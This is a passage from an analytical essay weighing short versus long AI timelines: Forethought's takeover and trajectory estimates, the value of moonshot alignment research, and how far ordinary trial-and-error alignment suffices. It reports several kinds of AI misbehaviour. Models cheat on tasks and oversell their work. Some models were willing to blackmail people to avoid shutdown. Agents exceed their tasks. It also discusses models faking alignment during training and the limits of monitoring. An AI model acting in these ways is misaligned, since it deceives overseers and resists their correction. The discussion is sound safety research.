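| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

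Making models more capable doesn't have to make them cheat often, since some of the strongest models cheat least. Capability may explain part of the gap between models, because more capable models can finish more tasks without cheating. It is less likely to explain the tenfold difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which are both among their developers' best models. Differences in training are a plausible cause, and if they are the cause, developers can already do a lot to reduce cheating.

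But the comparison can't show which training methods helped, or whether outside researchers contributed to them. A model could also score low partly because it can recognise tests, which partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's good results in Anthropic's alignment tests.

Yudkowsky would also question whether success against cheating will last. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he compared training a weak AI not to manipulate people with training it to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain contexts. As the AI became more capable, its general reasoning would probably override the exception. In the same way, an AI good at working out how to achieve its goals would rediscover manipulation, in forms that people couldn't detect. On this view, a method could remove nearly all the cheating from today's models and still do nothing to prevent a takeover by later ones.

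Developers could test part of this prediction by training two versions of each new generation of model, one with a particular alignment method and one without, and comparing how often they misbehave. They would need to use scenarios that the models couldn't recognise as tests. If the method kept reducing the odds of misbehaviour by a similar factor as capabilities rose, developers would have good reason to expect near-term work to help if timelines are short. If its effect shrank with each generation, even a large improvement in today's cheating rates would be a poor guide to the chance of success.

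## Is more at stake if AI comes soon or if it comes late?

For someone who cares about the long run, lowering the chance of an AI takeover by a given amount does more good if the future would go well afterwards. People who avoid a takeover might build a wonderful future, or they might end up under a few dictators who rule indefinitely. If the future would go better after AI arrives early than after it arrives late, or the reverse, that difference should affect how much weight each timeline gets.

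### Why the rest of the future matters

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a simple model in which the expected value of the future is roughly S × F. S is the probability that humanity gets through this century without losing nearly everything of value, for example to an AI takeover. F is how good the future would be on average if humanity survives in this sense, on a scale where 1 is about the best that could feasibly happen. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.005 to the expected value if F is 0.5, but only 0.0005 if F is 0.05.

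The model also shows why rescuing a very dangerous world may be worth less than it seems. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% chance of catastrophe and an F of 19%, while a badly run one has a 38% chance and an F of 1%. The average F is 10%. But if somebody's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run, because 38 of every 40 catastrophes occur in badly run worlds. The expected F after such a rescue is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, about a fifth of the average.

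This weakens Delaney's firefighting argument, which favors focusing on early arrival because so much of the risk is in those scenarios. If the risk is high because governments are unprepared and takeoff is fast, the same conditions could spoil the future in other ways. Forethought also mentions an opposite effect. If better algorithms can get far more out of each unit of computing power, AI may become dangerous sooner, but a good future could also achieve more. Forethought thinks this effect is weaker than the first, but calls that debatable.

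### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill apply this reasoning to AI timelines in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 research note from Forethought. They distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future. One is to make an AI takeover less likely, which they call takeover impact. The other, trajectory impact, is to make the future better if there is no takeover, for instance by preventing an AI-assisted coup.

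The newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives the formula. In slightly different notation, the gain from a piece of work on a given timeline is:

gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding takeover, and K is the value of the future if humanity avoids it. The labels 0 and 1 mark their values before and after the work. The first term is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact.

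Suppose P is 0.70 and K is 0.20, and someone raises both by 0.02. The takeover impact is 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004, and the trajectory impact is 0.72 × 0.02 = 0.0144, which is 3.6 times as much. Work on K isn't necessarily the better choice, though, because raising K by 0.02 may be much harder than raising P by the same amount. A company can invest in alignment research on its own, whereas many ways of improving K need regulation, sometimes across borders.

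Most alignment research aims at the first term, so to compare timelines, alignment researchers need to know K₀, the value the future would have without takeover, at each date.

### AI research automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045

Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development. If this happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build transformative AI, in a world much like the present one. Software improvements would probably drive a rapid takeoff, which would make it easier for one company or government to gain a decisive advantage.

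By the end of 2035, governments and businesses would have had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level. The United States would probably still be ahead, though perhaps with different companies or a government project in the lead, and China would have a substantial chance of leading instead. By the end of 2045, the two countries would be about equally likely to lead, and takeoff would probably be slower than at either earlier date.

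Taylor and MacAskill expect a later takeoff to be slower for two reasons. First, software can improve faster than chip factories can expand, and AI will probably automate the faster process first. Second, if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AI will arrive later and advance more slowly afterwards. A slow takeoff gives institutions more warning and more time to use AI systems that are still under control to work out what to do.

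### The estimate, factor by factor

To estimate K₀, Taylor and MacAskill assume that almost all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible one. They then estimate the chance of avoiding each of several ways to miss such a future:

- Fewer than 20 people gain control of nearly all the world's resources.
- Some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a great-power war, kills everyone or does lasting damage to civilisation.
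- Too few of the people with power have good-enough values, meaning values that careful reflection would turn into nearly the best ones.
- People reflect badly, for example by fixing their values too early or falling for a persuasive but false ideology, or they fail to reach good compromises with people whose values differ.

Each probability is conditional on no AI takeover and none of the earlier problems on the list happening, so the four can be multiplied. A fifth factor covers whatever else a near-best future requires. Both authors set it to 1 at every date, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

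| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough values in charge | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Sound reflection and compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
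| Product, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product, recomputed | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.0436 | 0.0681 | 0.0420 |

Taylor's figures for concentration of power come from a short calculation. If China gains a decisive advantage, Taylor puts the chance of extreme concentration at about 50%. If the United States does, the chance is 22% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045, because slower takeoff and better preparation make a coup harder. With Taylor's chances of each country gaining that advantage, the risk is:

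2027: 10% × 50% + 85% × 22% = 23.7%

2035: 30% × 50% + 55% × 10% = 20.5%

2045: 50% × 50% + 35% × 7% = 27.5%

These are close to the risks implied by the table, though the last would give 73% instead of 75%. The total risk barely changes, but in 2027 nearly four-fifths of it comes from an American coup, while in 2045 about nine-tenths comes from China. MacAskill's estimates follow the same pattern.

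The second factor changes little. If superintelligence comes later, there is more time for a war or an engineered pandemic to happen first, but better defences partly offset that added risk.

For the third factor, Taylor worries that decision-makers in a very fast takeoff would hastily lock in values that aren't quite right. Power could also end up with, say, 100 people, too many to count as extreme concentration but few enough that perhaps none has good values. MacAskill's numbers are much lower because he takes seriously the possibility that only people with broadly utilitarian sympathies would meet the standard. These lower numbers are the main reason his products are roughly a quarter of Taylor's.

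The fourth factor is the most speculative. Both authors think an open society is probably better at letting good ideas win. But MacAskill credits Taylor with the argument that advanced AI could spread ideologies so persuasive that only state control of information would protect people from them. That would favor futures led by China. Taylor adds that avoiding coups and takeover in a frantic 2027 would be stronger evidence of a competent society than avoiding them in a slower 2045.

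On Taylor's published estimates, the future without takeover is 1.29 times as valuable if AI comes in 2035 as if it comes in 2027. On MacAskill's, it is 1.54 times as valuable. Without intermediate rounding, these ratios are 1.31 and 1.56. The larger discrepancy is in Taylor's 2045 product, which should be 0.157, not 0.14. Correcting it lowers the ratio of 2035 to 2045 from 1.93 to 1.75. MacAskill's equivalent ratio is 1.62, compared with the published 1.58. Both still rank 2035 first, 2027 second and 2045 third, but MacAskill's values for 2027 and 2045 are almost equal.

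### How easily the order changes

Taylor and MacAskill warn that they could easily have put short timelines first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. They initially expected long timelines to come out ahead, because an early intelligence explosion seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds largely because China is more likely to lead if AI comes late.

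Small changes to Taylor's figures reverse the order. If the values and reflection factors for 2027 are each four percentage points higher, and those for 2035 are each four points lower, the products become 0.243 for 2027 and 0.239 for 2035. Taylor calls these inputs "illegible guesses", and nobody can estimate the quality of humanity's moral reflection over the next century to within four points. The two authors agree, but that isn't much reassurance, since they work together and drew on each other's arguments.

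Those two factors also account for most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027. Together they produce a ratio of 1.25 in Taylor's estimates, where the overall ratio is 1.31, and 1.47 in MacAskill's, where it is 1.56. Concentration of power, the factor with the most explicit reasoning behind it, contributes only 1.05 for Taylor and 1.08 for MacAskill.

Even taken at face value, the differences are modest. A ratio of 1.3 or 1.6 can't offset the nearly tenfold advantage that early arrival had in the example of a growing field, but it can decide a closer case. In the low-risk version of the firefighting example, early arrival needed a further advantage of a factor of about 1.5 to match late arrival. If "late" means 2035, the difference in stakes raises that factor to 1.9 on Taylor's estimates and 2.3 on MacAskill's. If it means 2045, the factor falls to 1.1 or 1.4. Anyone who bets on long timelines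 because more is at stake therefore needs to specify which years they mean.

### Researchers, funders and people working on the trajectory

The note reaches different conclusions for different kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Timelines with the most leverage |
|---|---|
| Direct work against takeover | The shorter end of 2 to 10 years |
| Funding for work against takeover | The longer end of 2 to 10 years |
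| Work on the quality of a future without takeover | More than 10 years |

Taylor and MacAskill leave the probability of each timeline out of these comparisons. By their figures, 2027 offers someone more leverage than 2035 if they could lower the risk of takeover by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in 2027 for each point they could lower it in 2035. They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would achieve this larger reduction.

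Money is harder to use well if AI comes soon. If AI research is automated in 2027, there is too little time to start organisations and train people, so funders may find few good uses for tens of billions of dollars. A slower, later takeoff might give funders a period when they could pay for large numbers of controlled, human-level AI researchers. They would be much easier to add than human staff, because every copy would have the same skills and none would need recruiting.

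The conclusion about trajectory impact depends mostly on the chance of avoiding takeover, because the value of trajectory work is multiplied by that chance. Taylor and MacAskill expect the chance to be higher on longer timelines, because more people will have worked on the problem. They also think slower takeoff makes it easier for weaker, trusted AI models to control stronger ones.

They are unsure whether people could do more or less to improve the future itself if AI came late. Researchers would understand the problems better, since serious public analysis of some of the main threats, such as AI-assisted coups, began only in the last few years. But today's safety community would probably have less influence over whoever was building AI. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% in 2027 and 90% in 2045. Trajectory work would then have 1.5 times as much leverage in 2045 if its ability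 to improve the future stayed the same, but less leverage than in 2027 if that ability fell by more than a third. A drop that large could easily happen if AI development moved to China or to a secretive government project.

Greenblatt takes this argument seriously but doubts that a large share of work should go to improving the trajectory, or that such work has more leverage on long timelines. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney, who commented on a draft of the note, lists better futures among the reasons to act on longer timelines, but also lists the greater chance of an autocracy leading AI development as a reason to discount them.

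Very short timelines may also leave too little time for work on the trajectory. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* acknowledges that research on neglected topics may take years to have any effect, as AI safety did. Forethought therefore thinks such work looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away.

### China's place in the estimate

The estimate depends on two separate claims: that China is more likely to lead if AI comes late, and that the future would be worse if China led.

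Recent evidence supports giving China only a small chance of leading on a 2027 timeline. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had rated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro level with an American model released eight months earlier and found the gap widening. But in July Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world. In Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the American lead "narrow and fragile". A lead of several months could be decisive if AI research is automated next year. It is very weak evidence about who will lead in 2045, when the outcome may depend on whether China can make its own advanced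 chips and build factories faster.

The second claim is harder to test. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025), Delaney, posting as OscarD, expects most people to live fairly well in a future led by the Chinese Communist Party, but thinks it would miss most of the value a future could have. Power would stay with one or a few leaders, and a closed society would be worse at discovering moral ideas very different from its own, such as concern for animals or digital minds. Delaney takes Taiwan's record as evidence that the problem is the system of government, not Chinese culture.

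The commenter Wei Dai replied that people in Western countries also hold some of the moral views Delaney would most dislike, such as the belief that certain thoughts deserve eternal punishment. He also doubted that Western institutions would survive the arrival of AGI, wherever it was built, and said he might slightly prefer a future dominated by the party. David Althaus then cited a survey of more than 1,000 people in which about 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment, compared with 10–14% of Americans. Wei Dai suspected that the Chinese participants had answered less carefully, but a co-author replied that the main results held without the attention checks. Still, a gap of a few percentage points between the two publics is weak evidence about which country's leaders would reflect better after gaining enormous power.

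Others are more certain. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it "essential" that the United States and its allies stay ahead, because AI will soon be powerful enough to repress people on an unprecedented scale. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from policies that hold back its Chinese competitors.

If a decisive Chinese advantage were no more likely than an American one to end in extreme concentration of power, Taylor's products would be 0.22 for 2027, 0.31 for 2035 and 0.20 for 2045, which leaves their order unchanged. But assumptions about China also influence the guesses about values and reflection. If those two factors were as high in 2045 as in 2035, the 2045 product would be 0.32, slightly more than the 2035 one. The case against long timelines therefore relies heavily on the two factors the authors find hardest to justify.

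### Other catastrophes and the safety of current AI

The risk of another catastrophe before superintelligence would have to be much higher than Taylor or MacAskill thinks to change their ranking. Taylor's advantage for 2035 over 2027 would disappear if the chance of avoiding other catastrophes in the 2035 scenario were about 73% instead of 96%. If the eight additional years caused the whole difference, they would add a risk of about 3.4% a year, or 24% in total. For comparison, Ord's *The Precipice*, as cited in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 10% for the whole century. The note also counts lesser disasters, so its figure should be somewhat higher than one for existential catastrophes alone, but 24% in eight years is still very pessimistic.

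The safety of current AI could matter more. Today's models first learn from vast amounts of human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of human values. Taylor and MacAskill suggest this may make them easier to train to act on those values than a system that learned from scratch by playing strategy games. If AI arrives soon, it will probably be a descendant of today's models, so an early arrival could be safer than one would expect from its speed. Taylor and MacAskill still expect takeover to be less likely overall if AI comes late, but they think this is the best argument against that view.

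A model that understands human values won't necessarily act on them, and METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models in July 2026 mainly to their limited capabilities. But if current methods prove unusually safe, the case for aiming trajectory work at long timelines weakens. With an 85% chance of avoiding takeover in 2027 and a 90% chance in 2045, that work would have only 1.06 times as much leverage at the later date, rather than the 1.5 times in the earlier example. Alignment researchers would also have less risk to remove if timelines are short, unless alignment had previously seemed almost hopeless in that case.

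## Does slow AI progress make alignment easy enough to do without speculative research?

Speculative research can only help if AI arrives late enough for somebody to finish it. But a later arrival also leaves more time for ordinary alignment work, which means training a model, looking for bad behaviour, correcting it and doing the same with the next model. That work might then be enough on its own. If fifteen years of it would make AI safe, even a very good theory that takes fifteen years to develop adds little.

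The objection is a problem for the argument from slow research, which depends on slow work being very valuable in long-timeline worlds. The longer a project takes, the more likely other people are to have solved the problem by the time it is ready.

### What ordinary methods gain from more time

Trial and error works in most technical fields. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth says humanity probably survives if it works for alignment too. Slow progress allows more rounds of trial and error before AI becomes dangerous, and a single round can achieve a lot. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that most of the heavily trained reasoning models of early 2025 were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added training data aimed at this kind of behaviour, and the rate of such behaviour in tests has been essentially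 zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September.

The field would also be larger. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and estimates that the number has grown 21% a year. At that rate, there would be about 4,000 after another ten years. The count is rough because the author guessed each team's size from staff pages and published work. One commenter suspected that the true number was 50–100% higher.

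Another commenter estimated that the number of people working on AI capabilities was growing by 30–40% a year. If both trends continued for ten years, there would be about 7 times as many safety researchers but 14 to 29 times as many capabilities researchers. Much of the extra time might therefore be spent making AI more powerful. Even so, more safety researchers would have examined each generation of models than if AI had arrived early.

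If takeoff is also slower, as Forethought expects, developers would have longer to test each system and to use moderately capable AI for alignment research. Forethought points out that if advanced AI arrives in 2035 or 2045 rather than 2027, fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity will have had eight or eighteen more years to progress.

More time might also bring more help from governments and the public. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Greenblatt has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with the political will for international coordination and a large investment in safety. He thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

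Government attention is the least dependable of these gains, because time alone won't make people prepare. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak says that society isn't ready for AI and shows no sign of getting ready. He says governments are neglecting biological and cyber threats, economic disruption and the protection of democracy, among other things.

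*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* puts more weight on extra time than most. It compares international regulation, a race by the United States and its allies to build safe AI first, and a global moratorium. If timelines are long enough, it favors regulation no matter how hard alignment is, partly because the science would have plenty of time to improve. This is a judgement about which policy is best, assuming all three are feasible, and it doesn't show that ordinary alignment methods would succeed.

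### What a moonshot adds in each case

Suppose AI has a 40% chance of arriving late, and ordinary methods have a 50% chance of failing if it arrives early and a 30% chance if it arrives late. The table gives the probability of each case and what a moonshot would add.

| | Ordinary methods suffice | Ordinary methods fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives early | 30%: nothing, since nobody finishes the moonshot or needs it | 30%: almost nothing, since people need the moonshot but haven't finished it |
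| AI arrives late | 28%: a little, as a check on methods that work anyway | 12%: a chance of preventing a takeover |

Nearly all the value comes from the 12% of cases in which AI arrives late and ordinary methods still fail. If the moonshot has a 2% chance of success, it lowers the overall chance of a takeover by:

P(late) × P(ordinary methods fail, given late) × P(moonshot succeeds) = 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.0024

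The whole programme would lower the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. If it took 300 person-years, each person-year would lower the risk by about eight in a million.

The middle term makes a very large difference:

| Chance that ordinary methods fail if AI arrives late | Reduction in takeover risk |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.72 percentage points |
| 60% | 0.48 |
| 30% | 0.24 |
| 7% | 0.056 |
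| 1% | 0.008 |

The 7% row uses Greenblatt's figure for a world that makes a serious effort. A ten-year programme has about a 24% chance of finishing in time under Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, and slightly more than 50% under Ord's. Switching from Kokotajlo's forecast to Ord's roughly doubles the value of a moonshot, whereas raising the chance that ordinary methods fail from 7% to 90% multiplies it by about thirteen. Someone deciding whether to start a moonshot may therefore learn more from studying how hard alignment is than from refining a forecast of when AI will arrive.

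The last term is easy to overestimate because it is the moonshot's chance of success in worlds where ordinary methods have failed, and alignment is probably hard for everybody in those worlds. Suppose the moonshot's average chance of success across all long-timeline worlds is 2%, and it is three times as likely to succeed where ordinary methods work as where they fail. Its chance of success where they fail is then only about 0.8%, and the reduction in risk falls from 0.24 to 0.10 percentage points.

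The logistic curve implies that a low chance of failure also weakens the case for ordinary research aimed at late arrival. The objection therefore supports working on early arrival at least as much as it supports choosing ordinary methods over moonshots.

### Flaws that testing doesn't reveal

Wentworth concludes instead that researchers should concentrate on worlds where trial and correction fails. If humanity probably survives wherever it works, he argues, then most of the worlds in which AI kills everyone are ones where it fails. A sudden takeoff or an AI that deliberately behaves well during tests could cause such a failure, but he thinks more mundane problems could too.

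Wentworth thinks training can hide problems. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard looks better while customers have as much trouble as before. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of what it does, similarly fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to see.

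People may also not know what to look for. Someone might ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, find that it works perfectly, and publish the plans without asking whether it could be turned into a bomb. Or the harm may take too long to appear, as it did with leaded gasoline. Engines ran more smoothly on it, and a laboratory test would have revealed the damage only if it had run for decades at large scale.

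A simple model shows how much this matters. Let h be the chance that advanced AI has a fatal flaw that no amount of testing would reveal beforehand. If it has no such flaw, suppose that the chance of running out of time to fix everything else halves with every five years of work. After T years, the chance that ordinary methods fail is:

h + (1 − h) × 0.5^(T ÷ 5)

| Chance of a flaw that testing can't reveal (h) | Failure after 7 years | After 15 years | After 30 years |
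|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 39% | 14% | 4% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 21% |
| 60% | 75% | 65% | 61% |

Waiting from year 15 to year 30 removes about three-quarters of the need for a moonshot if h is 2%, but almost none if h is 60%. The objection to moonshots is therefore strong only if testing would eventually reveal nearly every fatal flaw.

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, doubts that anyone has enough evidence to say that slow progress makes alignment that easy. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses a scale of difficulty that runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to settling whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. If developers only had to train away bad behaviour that they could easily detect, alignment would be about as hard as building a steam engine, and he expects them to manage it. But he thinks it could still be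 as hard as the Apollo programme. When he wrote in late 2025, people could still read what a model had done and judge whether it was acceptable, but they won't be able to do that when AI does things too complex for them to follow.

Hubinger had listed three ways in which training might produce a misaligned model in early 2024, with a probability that each would be a catastrophic problem:

- Training a model to predict text might be enough to make it misaligned. He gave this 5–10%, and has since lowered it to 1–5%.
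- Reinforcement learning might bring out a misaligned character that the model had picked up from its training text. He gave this 10–15%. It has happened, but so far the misaligned characters have been easy to detect.
- Training on long tasks in the real world might produce an agent that seeks power. He gave this 20–25%, still considers it the most worrying, and thinks developers have barely encountered it.

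The last of these could be particularly hard to correct. An AI trained to do long tasks, such as running a business for years, gets better results by acquiring resources and influence. If it develops long-term goals, it has a reason to appear aligned during training so that developers don't change those goals. Training that rewards only results then no longer puts any pressure on its real goals. So the good news about current models mostly concerns the problem Hubinger had thought least likely.

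Nate Soares of MIRI expects an even sharper break, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He thinks an AI's capabilities will at some point start to extend to new situations much better than its alignment, and that many of the properties that kept it safe will probably fail. If he is right, fifteen years of experience with weaker systems would be a poor guide to aligning an AI past that point.

But extra time could reduce h as well. Developers have to get the first truly dangerous system right, but they may still learn useful things from earlier ones. Hubinger recommends building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can practise finding and removing it. He thinks researchers are just becoming able to study the problem of long tasks this way. He also wants better interpretability and a better science of how training generalises. This is more ambitious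 than routine testing, but it is still experimental work on current models. Developers would need speculative research only if both routine testing and all of this work failed.

### Is alignment keeping pace?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that models' behaviour has improved in the ways developers can measure. Leike describes audits in which one AI puts a model into a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave, while another AI judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned on this measure than the models Anthropic had released four months earlier, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time.

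Leike doesn't think models merely learned to recognize the tests. Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and the final model was less aware and less misaligned. Earlier in 2025, he was worried enough to write an internal memo about the trend, but he now says the memo "didn't age well".

Results are worse where the work is hard to check. Greenblatt says in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that AIs often oversell their work, play down problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks. This is roughly what Wentworth's story about the dashboard predicts, although the models may also simply find these tasks harder. Leike reports little progress in overseeing difficult tasks that have no clear right answer, despite much of a year's work. He also says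 researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can understand what the models write.

Barak agrees that more capable models have been better aligned, but thinks the improvement is too small given the higher stakes. For example, suppose the rate of serious misbehaviour per task halves every year, while the number of high-stakes tasks that people give to AI triples. Serious incidents would then rise by 50% a year, even though the models were becoming better aligned.

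Slower AI progress could reverse this. If the number of high-stakes tasks tripled every two years instead, and the rate of misbehaviour still halved every year, incidents would fall by about 13% a year. But if alignment progress slowed by the same amount, so that the rate also took two years to halve, incidents would still rise by about 22% a year. Extra time makes ordinary methods more adequate only if alignment can improve without AI itself improving.

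There is some reason to doubt that slow AI progress makes alignment easy enough to do without speculative research. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that advances in alignment and monitoring have generally been closely intertwined with general progress in AI. He gives the example of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, which became possible only when companies built models that reason in writing. But Leike's account suggests that a team can improve a model's behaviour a good deal with fairly simple changes to its training data, which shouldn't require a more capable model.

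Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring models' written reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic shares this concern. Pachocki also thinks current training can be brittle in unfamiliar situations. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed their training not to manipulate people, but took other actions that went beyond their task. Pachocki warns that progress on alignment may not outpace progress in intelligence by enough.

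### A new kind of AI

As Paleka pointed out, if transformative AI arrives late, developers may have switched to a new design by then. Years spent correcting language models might then be of little help. How well ordinary methods work depends on how long researchers have worked with the kind of AI that turns out to be dangerous. If transformative AI arrives in 2041 but uses a design invented in 2037, researchers will have had four years to work with it.

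In the simple model, with h at 20%, ordinary methods have a 30% chance of failing after fifteen years of work and a 66% chance after four. Suppose AI arrives in fifteen years, with a 50% chance that such a late design change leaves only four years of useful work. The overall chance of failure is then 48%, and the moonshot in the example lowers takeover risk by 0.38 percentage points, compared with 0.24 if there is no late design change.

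That is probably too pessimistic about ordinary methods, because some of what people learn would still be useful after the change. Researchers would keep their experience of designing tests, governments would keep their inspectors, and older AI systems could help monitor the new ones. A change of design could also undermine a moonshot, because its theory may not fit the new AI.

A new design could also make alignment easier. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes Leike, who, like Forethought, says that language models are easier to align than the game-trained agents that once seemed the likely route to AGI. This one case is weak evidence about the next change in design, but it shows that a new design doesn't have to make alignment harder.

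### Why progress is slow

Sources disagree about whether late arrival means a slower takeoff. Forethought thinks it probably does. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* agrees, arguing that a longer path from today's AI to transformative AI must be more gradual. But Sam Altman has argued that "shorter timelines seem more amenable to coordination" and more likely to bring a slow takeoff. He cites the risk of a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly use once they had better methods or permission to continue. If the world builds chips for twenty years before someone finds the right method, AI could improve very quickly afterwards.

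Either side could be right, depending on what holds AI back.

If every improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, takeoff will probably be slow too, as Forethought argues. Researchers would then have many chances to correct ordinary alignment methods, using systems that differ only a little from one another. Speculative research would add the least in this case.

If AI is instead missing a few crucial ideas, capabilities could stall for years and then jump. Today's alignment methods might work poorly on the new systems, and a compute overhang could leave little time to adapt them. Benson-Tilsen expects AGI to arrive late because he thinks such ideas are missing. Someone who shares that view has a better argument for slow theoretical work than someone who expects slow, steady progress, even if both give the same median date for AGI.

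A shortage of computing power is more favorable to ordinary methods. Developers would probably keep refining their existing designs, so alignment techniques would carry over from one generation to the next. The shortage would also slow alignment experiments, but it would barely affect theoretical work. The main danger is that a new kind of chip or a large investment could end the shortage suddenly.

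A negotiated pause has more complicated effects. Governments are most likely to agree to one after seeing strong evidence that AI is hard to control, so ordinary methods are more likely than average to fail in worlds with a pause. If the pause stops the training of new models but chips keep improving, it also creates an overhang, meaning that AI capabilities could jump when training resumes.

A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* guessed that better algorithms and better chips contribute about equally to AI progress. By that estimate, a six-month pause in AI research gives people six more months with today's AI but three fewer months later, because AI will make up half of the lost progress once the pause ends. Another commenter thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it. If so, the three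 lost months would be worth thirty of today's, and the pause would hurt ordinary alignment methods more than it helped them.

By contrast, a month of moonshot work that doesn't need capable AI is worth about the same whenever it happens, so the same pause gives a theorist three extra months overall. A pause that also restricted chip production would avoid most of the overhang and be better for both kinds of research. Moonshots are therefore most useful if AI arrives late because of a long pause or a missing idea.

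The likelihood of a long pause is unclear. Barak thinks a pause is neither feasible nor practical and isn't confident that governments would use the time wisely. Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

### A long wait for superintelligence

David Manheim has argued that AI could match human abilities early but take many more years to reach superintelligence. Regulation, limited deployment and human oversight might keep human-level systems in check for a decade or two, but he doesn't expect them to control something far more intelligent than people. Aligning superintelligence would be a separate problem, and foundational research started now might be ready in time.

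This gives a moonshot some value in the early-arrival row of the table. Suppose a wait of this kind occurs in one in ten of the worlds where AI arrives early, and ordinary methods have a 50% chance of failing on superintelligence. The moonshot then gains another 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0006, or 0.06 percentage points, which raises its total from 0.24 to 0.30 percentage points.

Ordinary methods would also have those extra years, and human-level AI to help. The wait may also be unlikely unless somebody enforces it. Pachocki strongly expects that progress could continue at its present speed until AI is driving its own development, with jumps in capability over the next few years at least as large as the recent ones.

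## Could AI systems finish slow research in time?

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (April 2025), Nesov argued that an unfinished theory could still be valuable when transformative AI arrives, whereas both the case for slow research and most of the replies to it assume it would be worth almost nothing. If AI systems become good researchers before they become dangerous, they might finish in months what would have taken people decades. Nesov therefore thinks that even someone who considers long timelines very unlikely can reasonably work on problems that people alone have no hope of solving in time.

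Someone will have to tell the first AI systems that can do research what to work on, and can only choose among directions that people have already described well enough to hand over. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can serve as a prompt. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what alignment requires. Nesov thinks this matters most for agent foundations and decision theory. Interpretability and AI control (getting useful work out of a model safely even if it is misaligned) may produce useful results soon anyway.

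### What people would hand over

A recent result in quantum computing is a good, though unplanned, example of a handover. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials of degree d that take n yes-or-no variables and have values between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if such a polynomial has constant variance, then at least one variable has an influence of at least 1/poly(d), a bound that doesn't depend on n.

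They couldn't prove it, and an attempted proof in 2019 turned out to be wrong. But they did prove that if the conjecture is true, then on most inputs a quantum computer has at most a polynomial advantage over a classical one in how much of the data it must read to answer a yes-or-no question. An AI system proved the conjecture in November 2026, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*.

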